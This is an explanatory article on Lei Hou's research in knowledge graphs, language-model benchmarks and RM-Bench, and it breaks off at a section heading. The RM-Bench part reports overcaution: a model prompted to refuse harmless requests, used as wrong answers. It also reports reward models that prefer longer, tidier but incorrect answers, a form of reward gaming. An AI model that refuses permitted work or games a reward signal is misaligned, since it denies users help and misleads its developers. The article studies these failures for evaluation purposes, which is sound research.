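# Lei Hou's research on knowledge graphs, language-model evaluation and reward models

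## Lei Hou's career and his work on knowledge graphs

Lei Hou (侯磊) is an associate professor in the Department of Computer Science and Technology at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He belongs to the department's Knowledge Engineering Group, where he works mostly with Juanzi Li, a co-author on nearly all of his papers. He first researched online news, then knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as links between things. In recent years he has worked increasingly on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. This later work includes RM-Bench (2024), a test for the reward models that developers use to train chatbots.

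### Career and publications

Hou earned a bachelor's degree from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications in 2010 and a doctorate from Tsinghua in 2016, according to his official Tsinghua University profile, *Lei Hou*. He was a visiting scholar in Leuven in 2011 and in Singapore in 2014. After three years as a postdoctoral researcher at Tsinghua, he joined its faculty in July 2019. He lists his research interests as knowledge graphs and large language models. He describes his work on language models as evaluating and improving how they memorise, understand, apply and create knowledge.

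The computer-science bibliography DBLP lists him as *Lei Hou 0001* to distinguish him from 17 other researchers with the same name. In March 2026 his entry held 144 conference papers and 16 journal articles. He is first author of five of these, all published from 2013 to 2017 and all about news, including how to match readers' comments to the topics of a story and how to measure the public's influence on coverage. The later papers have other first authors, and Hou is usually listed near the end, next to Li. Author lists do not show who did what, so his own share in most of this work is unknown. Some papers name him as corresponding author, the person who answers for the paper after publication and who has often supervised it.

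One Chinese-language web search found no talks or interviews by Hou on AI safety or governance, though some may exist. His publications do include technical papers on safety, such as *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024).

### Basic terms

A knowledge graph, also called a knowledge base, stores facts about entities: people, places, teams, works. The simplest kind of fact is a triple such as (Paris, capital of, France). Real graphs also hold attributes, such as a height or a date, and qualifiers, which are facts about other facts. A small graph about a basketball player, with examples from one of Hou's papers, shows all of them:

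| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Relation | (LeBron James Jr., father, LeBron James) |
| Relation | (LeBron James, drafted by, Cleveland Cavaliers) |
| Attribute | (LeBron James, height, 206 centimetres) |
| Qualifier | ((LeBron James, drafted by, Cleveland Cavaliers), point in time, 2003) |

Entities also belong to concepts, such as "basketball player", and the concepts form a tree in which narrower ones sit under broader ones.

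A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.

A reward model scores answers to prompts. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train another language model, called the policy model, to give answers that score higher. They commonly train the reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a better one (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response). A training score can also come from checking an answer against a rule, a program or a piece of evidence. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward.

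### XLORE: joining encyclopedias across languages

Hou's group built XLORE, one of its knowledge graphs, from online encyclopedias. Hou is not an author of the first version, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2013) presented in *XLore*. They combined the English and Chinese Wikipedias with two Chinese encyclopedias, Baidu Baike and Hudong Baike, to remedy the shortage of Chinese knowledge in graphs that draw on Wikipedia alone. The later versions of XLORE extend this one.

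Wang and colleagues first had to assign types. Wikipedia sorts its articles into categories, but a category is often only a related topic. The article on European microstates belongs under both "Microstates" and "Europe", but only "Microstates" is a type. The team trained classifiers using logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to distinguish types from related topics. In English the most useful clue was whether the main word of a label is singular or plural. In Chinese it was whether one label contains the other. For example, 教育人物 ("educational person") contains 人物 ("person") and is a kind of person. This clue was not enough on its own, because 教育人物 also contains 教育 ("education") but is not a kind of education. The classifiers' F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were above 90%. The team kept the rejected links in the graph under a weaker label, "subtopic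 of".

The team then matched entities. Wikipedia already links some English articles to Chinese articles on the same subject, and the team used these pairs to train a model that predicts whether two articles describe the same thing from the pattern of links around them. They then used it to find new pairs. Because this method depends on articles having plenty of links, the team added missing links inside each encyclopedia before matching. They could then repeat the process, using each round's new pairs as evidence for the next. A third component filled gaps in Chinese infoboxes, the tables of facts beside an article. It used English articles to help train a program that extracts the missing values from Chinese text.

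The 2013 graph contained 7,854,301 individual entities, 856,146 classes and 71,596 properties. In *XLORE2*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2019) counted only 423,974 links between English and Chinese entities in XLORE. If the graph was still about its 2013 size, roughly one entity in nine had a counterpart in the other language.

Hou co-wrote XLORE2, which addressed this problem in three ways. It added more matches between entities. It aligned attributes, so that "date of birth" and 出生日期, for instance, count as one property and their facts can be merged or compared. It also inferred narrower types, such as labelling someone a basketball player where the source lists only a person. Jin and colleagues also built an entity linker, a program that connects a name in running text to the right entry in the graph, and used it to demonstrate the graph's coverage. According to DBLP, Hou co-wrote separate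 papers on all of these tasks between 2017 and 2019, including one on aligning infoboxes across languages and several on fine-grained types.

XLORE 3 followed in 2024, in a journal article by Kaisheng Zeng, Hailong Jin and others, including Hou. The article's title describes the graph as drawing on heterogeneous wiki sources and as multilingual, whereas the first XLORE was bilingual.

### KQA Pro: questions paired with programs

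A large knowledge graph is of little use to people who cannot query it, and most people ask questions in ordinary language. Simple questions, such as "Who is the father of LeBron James Jr.?", need a single fact, and programs could answer them well by 2020. Complex questions require several steps, such as following a chain of relations, comparing two numbers or counting the members of a set. On one earlier dataset, a system scored 96.52% on simple questions but 0.33% on questions that combined comparison with counting.

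Cao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *KQA Pro*, partly blame the data. Most datasets gave only questions and answers, so a model had to search an enormous number of possibilities for the reasoning that connects them. KQA Pro supplies that reasoning by pairing each question with a program that finds the answer in the graph. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2022 and lists Hou as corresponding author.

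The programs are in KoPL (Knowledge-oriented Programming Language), which the team designed for the purpose. It has 27 functions, each a basic operation on the graph. A program is a sequence

f₁(a₁, b₁) f₂(a₂, b₂) … fₙ(aₙ, bₙ)

in which aᵢ stands for the words a function needs from the question, such as a name or a relation, and bᵢ for results that earlier functions pass on to it. One question of the kind in the dataset is whether the father of LeBron James Jr. is taller than 180 centimetres. With the small graph above, a KoPL program can answer it in five steps:

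1. *Find* takes the name "LeBron James Jr." and returns that entity.
2. *Relate* takes the entity from step 1 and the words "father" and "forward". "Forward" means that it returns the object of the triple, the entity on the right. The result is LeBron James.
3. *FilterConcept* takes this result and the word "human", and discards anything that is not a human. LeBron James remains.
4. A query function looks up the attribute "height" and returns 206 centimetres.
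5. A verification function compares 206 with 180 and returns "yes".

A question that compares two people needs two such chains, joined by a function that selects between their results, so a program in general has the shape of a tree. Cao and colleagues also give each question's equivalent in SPARQL, a standard query language for graphs. A SPARQL query describes the whole pattern that the answer must fit at once, whereas KoPL shows the intermediate results, so a user who gets a wrong answer can look for the step that went wrong.

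#### How the team made the questions

Writing 120,000 programs by hand would have cost too much, so Cao and colleagues generated questions and programs together. They started from a dense portion of Wikidata, the free knowledge graph that accompanies Wikipedia. This portion had 16,960 entities and about 900,000 facts of the three kinds. They added 3,000 entities that share a name with another entity, so that a name alone would not always identify an entity.

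Question generation had two stages. In the first, "locating", the generator picked an entity or a set of entities and described it without necessarily naming it, such as the basketball player that the Cleveland Cavaliers drafted. One of the seven ways to do this was recursive. It replaced a name inside the description with another description, so that "the Cleveland Cavaliers" became "the basketball team with more than three million social media followers", which added a step to the question. In the second stage, "asking", one of nine templates turned the description into a question about something such as a name, a count, a date or the largest member of a set. Each piece of the question came with matching pieces of KoPL and SPARQL, so the full program matched the question by construction.

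The team kept only questions with exactly one answer. For example, a question about the population of Akron, Ohio, had to specify a year because the graph holds several figures. They produced ten answer choices for each question by running the SPARQL query with one condition missing. The wrong choices tend to meet most of the conditions, so a model that ignores part of the question can easily pick one.

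Template questions are stilted, and a model trained on them might learn little beyond the templates, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rewrote each question in natural English with the help of a flowchart of its program. Five other workers then checked each rewrite. The team rejected a rewrite if more than two checkers thought the meaning had changed, if its average fluency score was below 3 out of 5, or if it was too similar to the original wording.

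The result is 117,970 questions with 24,724 different answers. Of these questions, 73.7% require more than one hop between entities, and 4.7% require at least five. The average program has just under five functions.

#### What the tests showed

Cao and colleagues held back 11,797 questions to test two approaches. The established systems gather part of the graph around the question and rank its entities as possible answers. The team's own systems translate the question into a program or query and run it. For the translation, the team tried a plain recurrent neural network (RNN) trained from scratch and BART, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They also asked human experts to answer 200 of the test questions by searching the graph.

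| System | All questions | Comparisons | Qualifiers | Answers absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KVMemNet (ranking) | 16.61% | 1.17% | 18.47% | 0.06% |
| EmbedKGQA (ranking) | 28.36% | 11.93% | 25.20% | 0.06% |
| RGCN (ranking) | 35.07% | 30.03% | 27.61% | 0.00% |
| RNN, writes KoPL | 43.85% | 65.90% | 22.19% | 34.96% |
| BART, writes SPARQL | 89.68% | 96.12% | 83.09% | 87.88% |
| BART, writes KoPL | 90.55% | 95.51% | 84.76% | 89.59% |
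| Human experts | 97.50% | 100.00% | 95.65% | 100.00% |

EmbedKGQA had scored 94.8% on the three-hop questions of an older dataset, MetaQA, whose questions came from 36 templates and ignored attributes. Its fall to 28.36% suggests that the older scores were a poor measure of performance on complex questions in general. The last column covers questions whose answers had never occurred in training. The ranking systems got almost none of these right, and Cao and colleagues conclude that they had memorised their training data. A system that writes a program only needs to know how to look up the answer.

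The paper attributes the gains to the programs, which let a model learn the intermediate steps. But the RNN learned from the same programs and reached 43.85%, less than nine points above the best ranking system, while BART reached 90.55%. Much of the improvement seems to come from BART's earlier training on text, combined with the programs. KoPL scores less than a point higher than SPARQL, so the main argument for it is that it is easier to read and correct.

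BART's best score is seven points below that of the human experts. The experts were tested on only 200 questions, so their score is uncertain by two or three points, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. On counting questions, though, BART did slightly better than the experts (86.68% against 83.33%), although the 200 questions probably included only about 20 of these.

In a harder test, Cao and colleagues trained BART on questions with short programs and tested it on questions with longer programs made of familiar functions. Accuracy fell to 77.86%, and to 61.46% on questions with qualifiers. Even the main test is fairly easy for the models, because its questions came from the same generator as the training questions and each has a single answer in the graph, neither of which is guaranteed for questions people type into a search box.

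Several later papers by the group build on KoPL. Hou co-wrote VisKoP (2023), a visual interface for it, and his profile lists a best-paper award from the conference track where VisKoP appeared. Most graphs have no collection of questions and programs to train on. KB-Plugin, by Jiajie Zhang, Shulin Cao and colleagues (2024), addresses this with two add-on modules for a language model. The first learns how a particular graph is organised, without human-made examples. The second learns from a richly annotated graph how to use that kind of information to write programs, and can then do so for a new graph. KB-Plugin outperformed earlier methods for graphs without such training data, while using a language model one twenty-fifth the size. In the same year, Jinxin Liu and colleagues, including Hou, reported that large language models could understand formal query languages about as well as people,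 but still had trouble writing correct queries after seeing only a few examples. The models did better with languages that resemble ordinary English, which gives some support to KoPL's design.

### Events: the MAVEN datasets

Knowledge graphs represent stable facts well but are less suited to events. In the sentence "The earthquake damaged the bridge, and the city closed it the next day", the interesting information is the three events (the earthquake, the damage and the closure) and how they are connected. To extract this information from text, a model has to detect the events, identify who and what took part, and work out how the events relate. Hou's colleagues created MAVEN (2020), a dataset for detecting events. Hou was not an author of MAVEN, but he co-wrote three extensions of it, all listed in DBLP.

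MAVEN-ERE (2022), by Xiaozhi Wang, Yulin Chen and colleagues, adds four kinds of relations between events. Coreference means that two expressions refer to the same event, as when "the earthquake" is later called "the quake". Temporal relations put events in order, and causal relations connect causes to effects, such as the earthquake to the damage. Subevent relations connect an event to a larger one that it is part of, such as a battle to a war. Earlier work often treated these relations separately, although they constrain each other (for example, a cause cannot come after its effect).

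MAVEN-Arg (2023), by Wang, Hao Peng and colleagues, adds the participants and circumstances of each event, which linguists call arguments. In the example, the bridge is the thing damaged and the city is what closes it. The scheme covers 162 event types and 612 roles, each with a definition and examples written by experts. Human annotators marked 290,613 arguments for 98,591 events, about three per event. They searched the whole document, not just the sentence describing the event, and included arguments that are not named entities. With MAVEN-Arg, the MAVEN datasets cover event detection, arguments and relations on the same texts. The task was difficult for both fine-tuned models and commercial large language models.

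MAVEN-Fact (2024), by Chunyang Li, Peng and colleagues, concerns factuality, or whether a text presents an event as having happened. "The city closed the bridge", "the city may close the bridge" and "the city denied closing the bridge" all mention a closure, but only the first says it happened. A database built without this distinction would include events that never took place.

In 2024 general-purpose language models were still worse at extracting events than specially trained small models. Mengna Zhu and colleagues, again including Hou, combined the two in a system called LC4EE. A small model extracts the events, and a large one corrects its mistakes using automatically generated feedback. This improved results on MAVEN-Arg and on ACE 2005, an older standard dataset.

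### Knowledge inside language models

All of this work keeps facts outside the model, in a graph or a set of annotations, whereas other researchers tried to train the model itself to hold them. KEPLER, by Xiaozhi Wang, Tianyu Gao and colleagues other than Hou, trains a single model to predict hidden words in text and, at the same time, to tell true triples of a knowledge graph from false ones. The model represents each entity by reading a written description of it, so both tasks shape the same network. Hou co-wrote a survey of this field, *A Survey of Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), with Linmei Hu as first author. In 2023, Hou and his colleagues used a benchmark called KoLA to study how much language models know without such help.

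## Testing what language models know and how they handle long texts, 2023–2024

### KoLA: four levels of knowledge

KoLA (Knowledge-oriented LLM Assessment) tests what language models know about the world and what they can do with that knowledge. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *KoLA*, took its structure from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that educators use to rank learning goals from simple recall upwards. Hou is one of the paper's 35 authors. The benchmark has 19 tasks at four levels:

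| Level | What the model has to do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering | Complete a sentence made from a knowledge-graph triple | 3 |
| Understanding | Find concepts, entities, events and their relations in a text | 8 |
| Applying | Answer questions that require several facts, including some from KQA Pro | 6 |
| Creating | Continue a history, a news story or a piece of fiction with plausible events | 2 |

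A comparison between models is unfair if one of them was trained on the test material, so Yu and colleagues used two kinds of text. Most tasks draw on Wikipedia, which the team assumes was in every model's training data, so the scores measure how much each model learned from the same source. One task at each level uses news and amateur fiction from roughly the previous 90 days, which is unlikely to be in a model's training data. The team planned a new "season" every three months, each with at least 500 new articles. The paper reports the first two, from June and September 2023.

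The tasks use different measures, so a raw score of 40 may be good on one and poor on another. Yu and colleagues therefore standardise the scores. For task *i* and model *j*, they compute

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the model's raw score on the task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the models' scores on it. They then rescale every z so that the lowest result in the whole table becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. Average performance now falls at the same number on every task, which makes it easy to see where a model is strong. The drawback is that the scores are relative. Adding one very strong model can lower the scores of all the others, even though they perform exactly as before.

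The creating level needed a way to detect invented content. A model first receives the opening of a text and writes a continuation, T. It then receives the same opening together with a list of the events in the human-written continuation, R, and writes a second version, Tₖ. If T and Tₖ are similar, the model came up with realistic events without help. If they differ, it probably made up other events. The same model writes both versions, so its writing style should affect the comparison very little. The full score is the average of three similarities:

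x = ⅓ [sim(T, R) + sim(T, Tₖ) + sim(Tₖ, R)]

Here sim measures how much wording two texts share. The comparisons with R are needed because a model could write the same thing twice without using the list of events. Human ratings of the continuations' faithfulness correlated at 0.61 with the similarity of T and Tₖ. The measure treats any departure from the original events as an error, which is reasonable for history but harsh on fiction, where a different plot development may be just as good.

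Yu and colleagues tested 28 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 came first overall and at every level except creating, where the company's older InstructGPT was slightly ahead. Models whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download scored below average as a group, but one of them, Tulu, came fourth overall with only 7 billion parameters.

The team also compared models fine-tuned to follow instructions with models that were not. Among those without this training, larger models tended to remember more facts (a rank correlation of 0.79 between size and memory). Among the fine-tuned models, that correlation was only 0.34, but size was more strongly correlated with the ability to apply knowledge (0.53, against 0.02 without fine-tuning). The team concludes that instruction training brings out the abilities of large models and may harm their memory. The evidence is weak because the two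 groups are small and contain different models. A better test would compare the same models before and after fine-tuning.

In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (2023), Bai, Ying and colleagues, with Hou as corresponding author, had GPT-4 write 10,000 new questions and grade the answers of eight other models, because fixed test questions can leak into training data. Grading by GPT-4 risks a bias towards a particular style. In the team's own test, it preferred answers reworded by ChatGPT to the originals, although human annotators had judged them equal in quality. The team therefore proposed having several models examine one another and combining their evaluations. RM-Bench later tested reward models for a similar bias.

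### WaterBench: the cost of a hidden mark

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in generated text that lets a detector recognise the text as machine-made. *WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), again with Hou as corresponding author, measured how much watermarks harm a model's answers.

The watermarks they tested work while the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a large vocabulary. The watermarking program divides this vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list in a way that looks random but that the detector can reproduce. A "hard" watermark lets the model use only green tokens, while a "soft" one raises the scores of green tokens so that the model picks them more often. The detector then counts the green tokens and computes

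z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

where N is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. WaterBench counts a text as watermarked if z is above 4.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green. An ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If it contains 130, z is 30/√50, or about 4.2, and the detector reports a watermark. But in an answer of 10 tokens, even 10 green ones give a z of only 3.2. Short answers therefore need a smaller green list, which leaves the model fewer words to choose from.

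Every method thus has a trade-off between detection and quality, and a developer can make a watermark look harmless by making it weak. Tu and colleagues avoided this by first adjusting each method until the detector caught the same share of watermarked texts, either 95% or 70%. Only then did they compare quality, on nine tasks that ranged from factual questions to summaries and open-ended instructions. These are the results for Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters:

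| Watermark | Quality at 95% detection | Loss | Quality at 70% detection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | – | 28.3 | – |
| Hard | 10.1 | 64.1% | 18.4 | 35.1% |
| Soft | 10.7 | 62.3% | 18.6 | 34.4% |
| GPT (one fixed green list) | 9.1 | 67.9% | 14.5 | 48.7% |
| V2 (a revised soft watermark) | 11.2 | 60.3% | 19.5 | 31.2% |

The GPT watermark has the lowest quality score in both settings. But its score at 70% detection (14.5) is higher than V2's at 95% (11.2), so a study that didn't compare methods at the same detection rate could have ranked it above V2, the best method.

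False alarms were rare, but the loss of quality was severe, especially on open-ended instructions. Without a watermark, GPT-4 rated Llama 2's answers to these instructions above those of an older OpenAI model in 54.7% of cases. With any of the four watermarks at 95% detection, this fell to about 1% or less. Human judges' ratings of samples from the 70% setting largely matched GPT-4's. InternLM, the other model in the study, also lost more than 60% of its overall quality at 95% detection.

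The detection rates are averages over all nine tasks, and they varied widely from task to task. In the 70% setting, the detector caught nearly all of Llama 2's long answers to short questions, but on factual questions with short answers it caught none for three of the watermarks and 11.8% for the fourth. Both models were small, so the losses may differ in size for larger models.

### LongBench and LongBench v2

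Most language models of early 2023 could take in only a few thousand tokens at once, too few for a book or a large program. As developers extended this limit, called the context window, they needed to know whether models could use all the text that now fitted. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023), including Hou, built *LongBench* to test this. Several of the team also worked for Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, some of which appear in the results below.

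LongBench has 4,750 items from 21 datasets, in English, Chinese and programming languages. The English texts average 6,711 words and the Chinese ones 13,386 characters. The tasks include answering questions about one or several documents, summarising, and completing code. In one artificial task, the model is given 30 passages and has to find the one that a summary describes. In another, it has to count the different passages in a collection with many repeats.

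OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored highest of the eight models in the first test, averaging 44.7 out of 100. ChatGLM2-6B-32k, a much smaller model from the GLM family, averaged 41.4. GPT-3.5 found the right English passage 71% of the time but counted the passages correctly only 4.5% of the time, and no model exceeded 6.5% on counting. The models were evidently much better at locating a piece of information in a long text than at reasoning about the text as a whole.

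Bai and colleagues also compared short and long items from the same tasks to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. GPT-3.5's score was 17% lower on texts of more than 8,000 words than on those under 4,000, while ChatGLM2-6B-32k's was only 4% lower. A common workaround is retrieval, in which a search program gives the model only the most relevant passages. Retrieval raised the question-answering scores of Llama 2, which had a short context window, by 21%, but slightly lowered the scores of the two models with longer windows.

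The LongBench team acknowledged or tested for two weaknesses in the benchmark. It scores many answers by their overlap with a reference answer, which can penalise a correct answer for being longer. Some questions also use well-known Wikipedia material, so a model may be able to answer them without the documents. On one such dataset, GPT-3.5 scored 51.6 with the documents and 31.7 without them.

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *LongBench v2*, addressed both problems with 503 new multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Hou is again a co-author. The texts are all in English and run from 8,000 to 2 million words, with a median of 54,000. The team recruited 97 people with or studying for university degrees, who uploaded documents they had read or used themselves, such as novels, financial reports and code, and wrote questions about them. Each question then had to pass two checks:

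1. Three fast language models tried to answer it. If all three succeeded, the author had to make it harder.
2. A human expert tried to answer it with the help of a search function. If the expert succeeded within three minutes, the question also went back to its author.

The experts could give up after 15 minutes, and did so on 8% of the questions. Their accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. Among the models that answered directly, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with 50.1%. Its score fell to 33.1% without the documents, so having them helped. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 57.7%.

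The human score is a poor guide to how well people understand long texts, because some of the documents take hours to read and the second check removed questions that the experts found easy. With only 503 questions, o1-preview's four-point lead over the human score could also be due to chance. Its lead over GPT-4o is larger, and is consistent with the finding that asking openly available models to write out their reasoning raised their scores by 3.4 points on average.

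Later models have surpassed these scores. The official leaderboard of *LongBench v2* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, at 63.3%. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, gives a best score of 82.36, but its table does not name the model or the test conditions. Long texts remain a problem, however. *LongBench Pro* (2026), which tested 46 models on 1,500 English and Chinese items, found that models could usually make good use of less text than their developers claimed, and that training for long texts helped more than making a model larger.

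### LongAlign: training models to follow long instructions

*LongAlign* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, including Hou, 2024) presents a recipe for further training language models to carry out instructions about long documents. Extending a model's context window does not by itself teach it to do this.

To create training examples, the team collected 10,000 long texts from nine sources, including books, encyclopedias, academic papers and code, and had Anthropic's model Claude 2.1 write a task and an answer for each. The examples were 8,000 to 64,000 tokens long. The team mixed them with ordinary short conversations so that the model being trained would not lose its ability to handle those. To measure the effect of the training, they wrote LongBench-Chat, a set of 50 realistic questions about long texts, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10 against human-written ones.

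| Long examples in training | Long questions (LongBench-Chat) | Short conversations (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.73 | 5.34 |
| 5,000 | 5.97 | 5.51 |
| 10,000 | 6.21 | 5.50 |

These scores are for ChatGLM3-6B, whose context window the team had already extended to 64,000 tokens. Most of the gain came from the first 5,000 examples, without worsening performance on short conversations. The variety of the long texts also mattered. Training on 12,000 examples from an earlier dataset, whose long texts were only papers and books, gave a score of 4.46.

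#### Packing, sorting and weighting

Mixing long and short examples wastes computing time. When several processors share a batch, those with short examples wait until the one with the longest finishes. Bai and colleagues tried two remedies. Packing joins examples end to end until they fill the maximum length, while preventing the model from mixing up their contents. Sorted batching puts examples of similar length in the same batch. Both cut training time by more than half.

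Packing also changes how much each example counts. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the words of the correct answers. With packing, the standard calculation averages the loss within each pack and then across packs. Suppose four examples, each with a 100-token answer, are split between two packs. Example A comes with a long document and fills the first pack alone, while B, C and D share the second.

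| Example | Pack | Average loss per token | Intended weight | Weight with packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

If all examples counted equally, the loss would be (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. With packing, it is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Example A counts three times as much as any other only because its document is long. Within a pack, examples with longer answers also count more. If D's answer had 400 tokens, D would count four times as much as B or C.

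The remedy is to multiply each example's total loss by K/(NM), where K is the number of packs, N is the number of tokens in that example's answer, and M is the number of examples. A's total loss of 300 becomes 300 × 2/(100 × 4) = 1.5. The other three losses become 0.5 each, so their pack also totals 1.5. The average of the two packs is 1.5, as intended.

Weighting raised the LongBench-Chat score from 5.76 to 6.21 for ChatGLM3-6B and from 5.89 to 6.10 for Llama 2. Sorted batching, which does not need this correction, did worse than weighted packing on ChatGLM3-6B (5.40) but better on Llama 2 (6.38). The benchmark has only 50 questions, so differences of this size do not establish which method is better, though the saving in time is much clearer.

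### LongWriter: getting models to write more

By 2024 many models could read 100,000 tokens but would not write more than about 2,000 words, even when a user asked for 10,000. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, with Hou as a co-author, found this in all eight models that they tested. Their explanation was that the models had hardly ever seen a longer answer during fine-tuning. To test it, they fine-tuned the same model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of a dataset, removing answers above a different length each time:

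| Longest answer in the training data | Longest answer the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 500 words | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | about 1,800 words |

Developers often use one model's answers to train another, which passes the limit on. The team therefore needed a way to get long texts out of models that would not write them in one go. Their solution, AgentWrite, has two stages:

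1. *Plan.* The model turns the user's request into an outline, with a main point and a word count of 200 to 1,000 for each paragraph.
2. *Write.* The model writes one paragraph at a time. Each time it sees the request, the outline and everything it has written so far.

With AgentWrite, GPT-4o could produce about 20,000 words. Bai and colleagues scored its answers on how closely they matched the requested length, with 100 for an exact match. For a 10,000-word request, an answer of 5,000 words scores 50 and one of 20,000 scores 67. On requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words, AgentWrite raised GPT-4o's length score from 5.6 to 86.8 without lowering the quality of the text, as graded by GPT-4o itself. The texts sometimes repeated earlier points. Writing all the paragraphs at the same time would be faster but made the results less coherent.

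The team then used AgentWrite and GPT-4o to create 6,000 long examples, most of them between 2,000 and 10,000 words, and added them to 180,000 ordinary ones. They gave every token equal weight, whereas LongAlign had given every example equal weight. Under LongAlign's rule, each word of a 10,000-word answer counts only a hundredth as much as a word of a 100-word answer, and the models learned long writing less well. The best rule therefore depends on whether the long part of an example is the document or the answer.

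After this training, GLM-4-9B could write 10,000 to 20,000 words in a single answer. Its length score on the longest requests was 80.3, compared with 0 after training on the ordinary examples alone. The team also tried 6,000 existing texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words, paired with instructions that a model had written to match them, but the score stayed at 0. They suggest that many of the texts were poor and that the instructions did not resemble real requests.

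Finally, the team trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, using direct preference optimization (DPO). This raised its length score on the longest requests to 90.3. Its overall score, the average of length and quality, was 84.0, ahead of GPT-4o at 78.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 80.7. The lead came entirely from length, since GPT-4o scored higher on quality, 91.8 to 85.4. When people compared answers from the new model and GPT-4o directly, the two tied.

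## RM-Bench and the test of substance against style, from October 2024

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, even when the wrong one is longer or better formatted. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used it to compare nearly 40 reward models. Yantao Liu of Fudan University is the first author, and Hou is the fifth of six. Liu and colleagues gave a talk on the work at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

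The best-known earlier test was RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better of two answers higher. Many of the chat items pair an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. The strong model's answer is usually better, but it also tends to be longer and tidier, so a reward model can often pick it by style alone. Several reward models scored 98% or more on these items.

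RewardBench also had harder parts, with deliberately misleading answers and code containing small bugs. The reward model FsfairX scored 99.4% on RewardBench's ordinary chat items, 65.1% on its hard ones, and 61.3% on RM-Bench's chat items.

### How reward models learn, and how the test scores them

Training on chosen and rejected responses usually means minimising the loss

L = −E[log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))]

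where x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected response, R is the reward, and E is the average over all training pairs. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the loss for the pair is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13.

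The training loss depends on which answer won but not on why, so if longer answers win more often, a reward model can reduce its loss by rewarding length. In public training sets, the chosen response is the longer one 56–63% of the time, according to earlier research cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length.

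RM-Bench measures accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher reward:

Accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ 1[R(x, y⁺) > R(x, y⁻)]

D is the set of test pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives 50%.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. These are the rewards from a model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B:

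| Answer | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The cat illustrates quantum superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence, with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence, plus a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

The factual error lowered the reward by 0.01, while the extra remark raised it by 0.19. The model therefore narrowly gets the first comparison right but scores the longer wrong answer above the correct one.

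### How the team built the items

In most pairs, GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a reward model could not succeed by recognising the stronger writer. The benchmark has 1,327 items in four areas:

| Area | Items | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | Factually accurate | Contains factual errors |
| Code | 228 | Passes automatic tests | Fails them |
| Math | 529 | Matches the known solution | Does not match it |
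| Safety | 441 | Helps with a harmless request or refuses a harmful one | Does the opposite |

For chat, the team took questions from the AlpacaEval benchmark and kept only those that depended on facts about the world. They then prompted a model to insert factual errors into the correct answers. Human annotators checked both versions, and the team dropped an item if either failed. The paper's text gives 183 chat items after this step, but its table gives 129, the figure used in the total above.

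For code and math, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the team kept one correct and one incorrect answer. They dropped questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. The paper reports 447 math questions at the start and 529 math items at the end, so either some questions produced more than one item or one of the figures is wrong.

The safety part includes 157 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The wrong answers to these are refusals from GPT-4o, which the team had instructed to be overcautious. The other 284 requests are harmful, and the correct answer to each is a refusal. The wrong answers to these came from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B. A reward model might therefore detect the source of an answer here, as it could in RewardBench.

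### Three styles and nine comparisons

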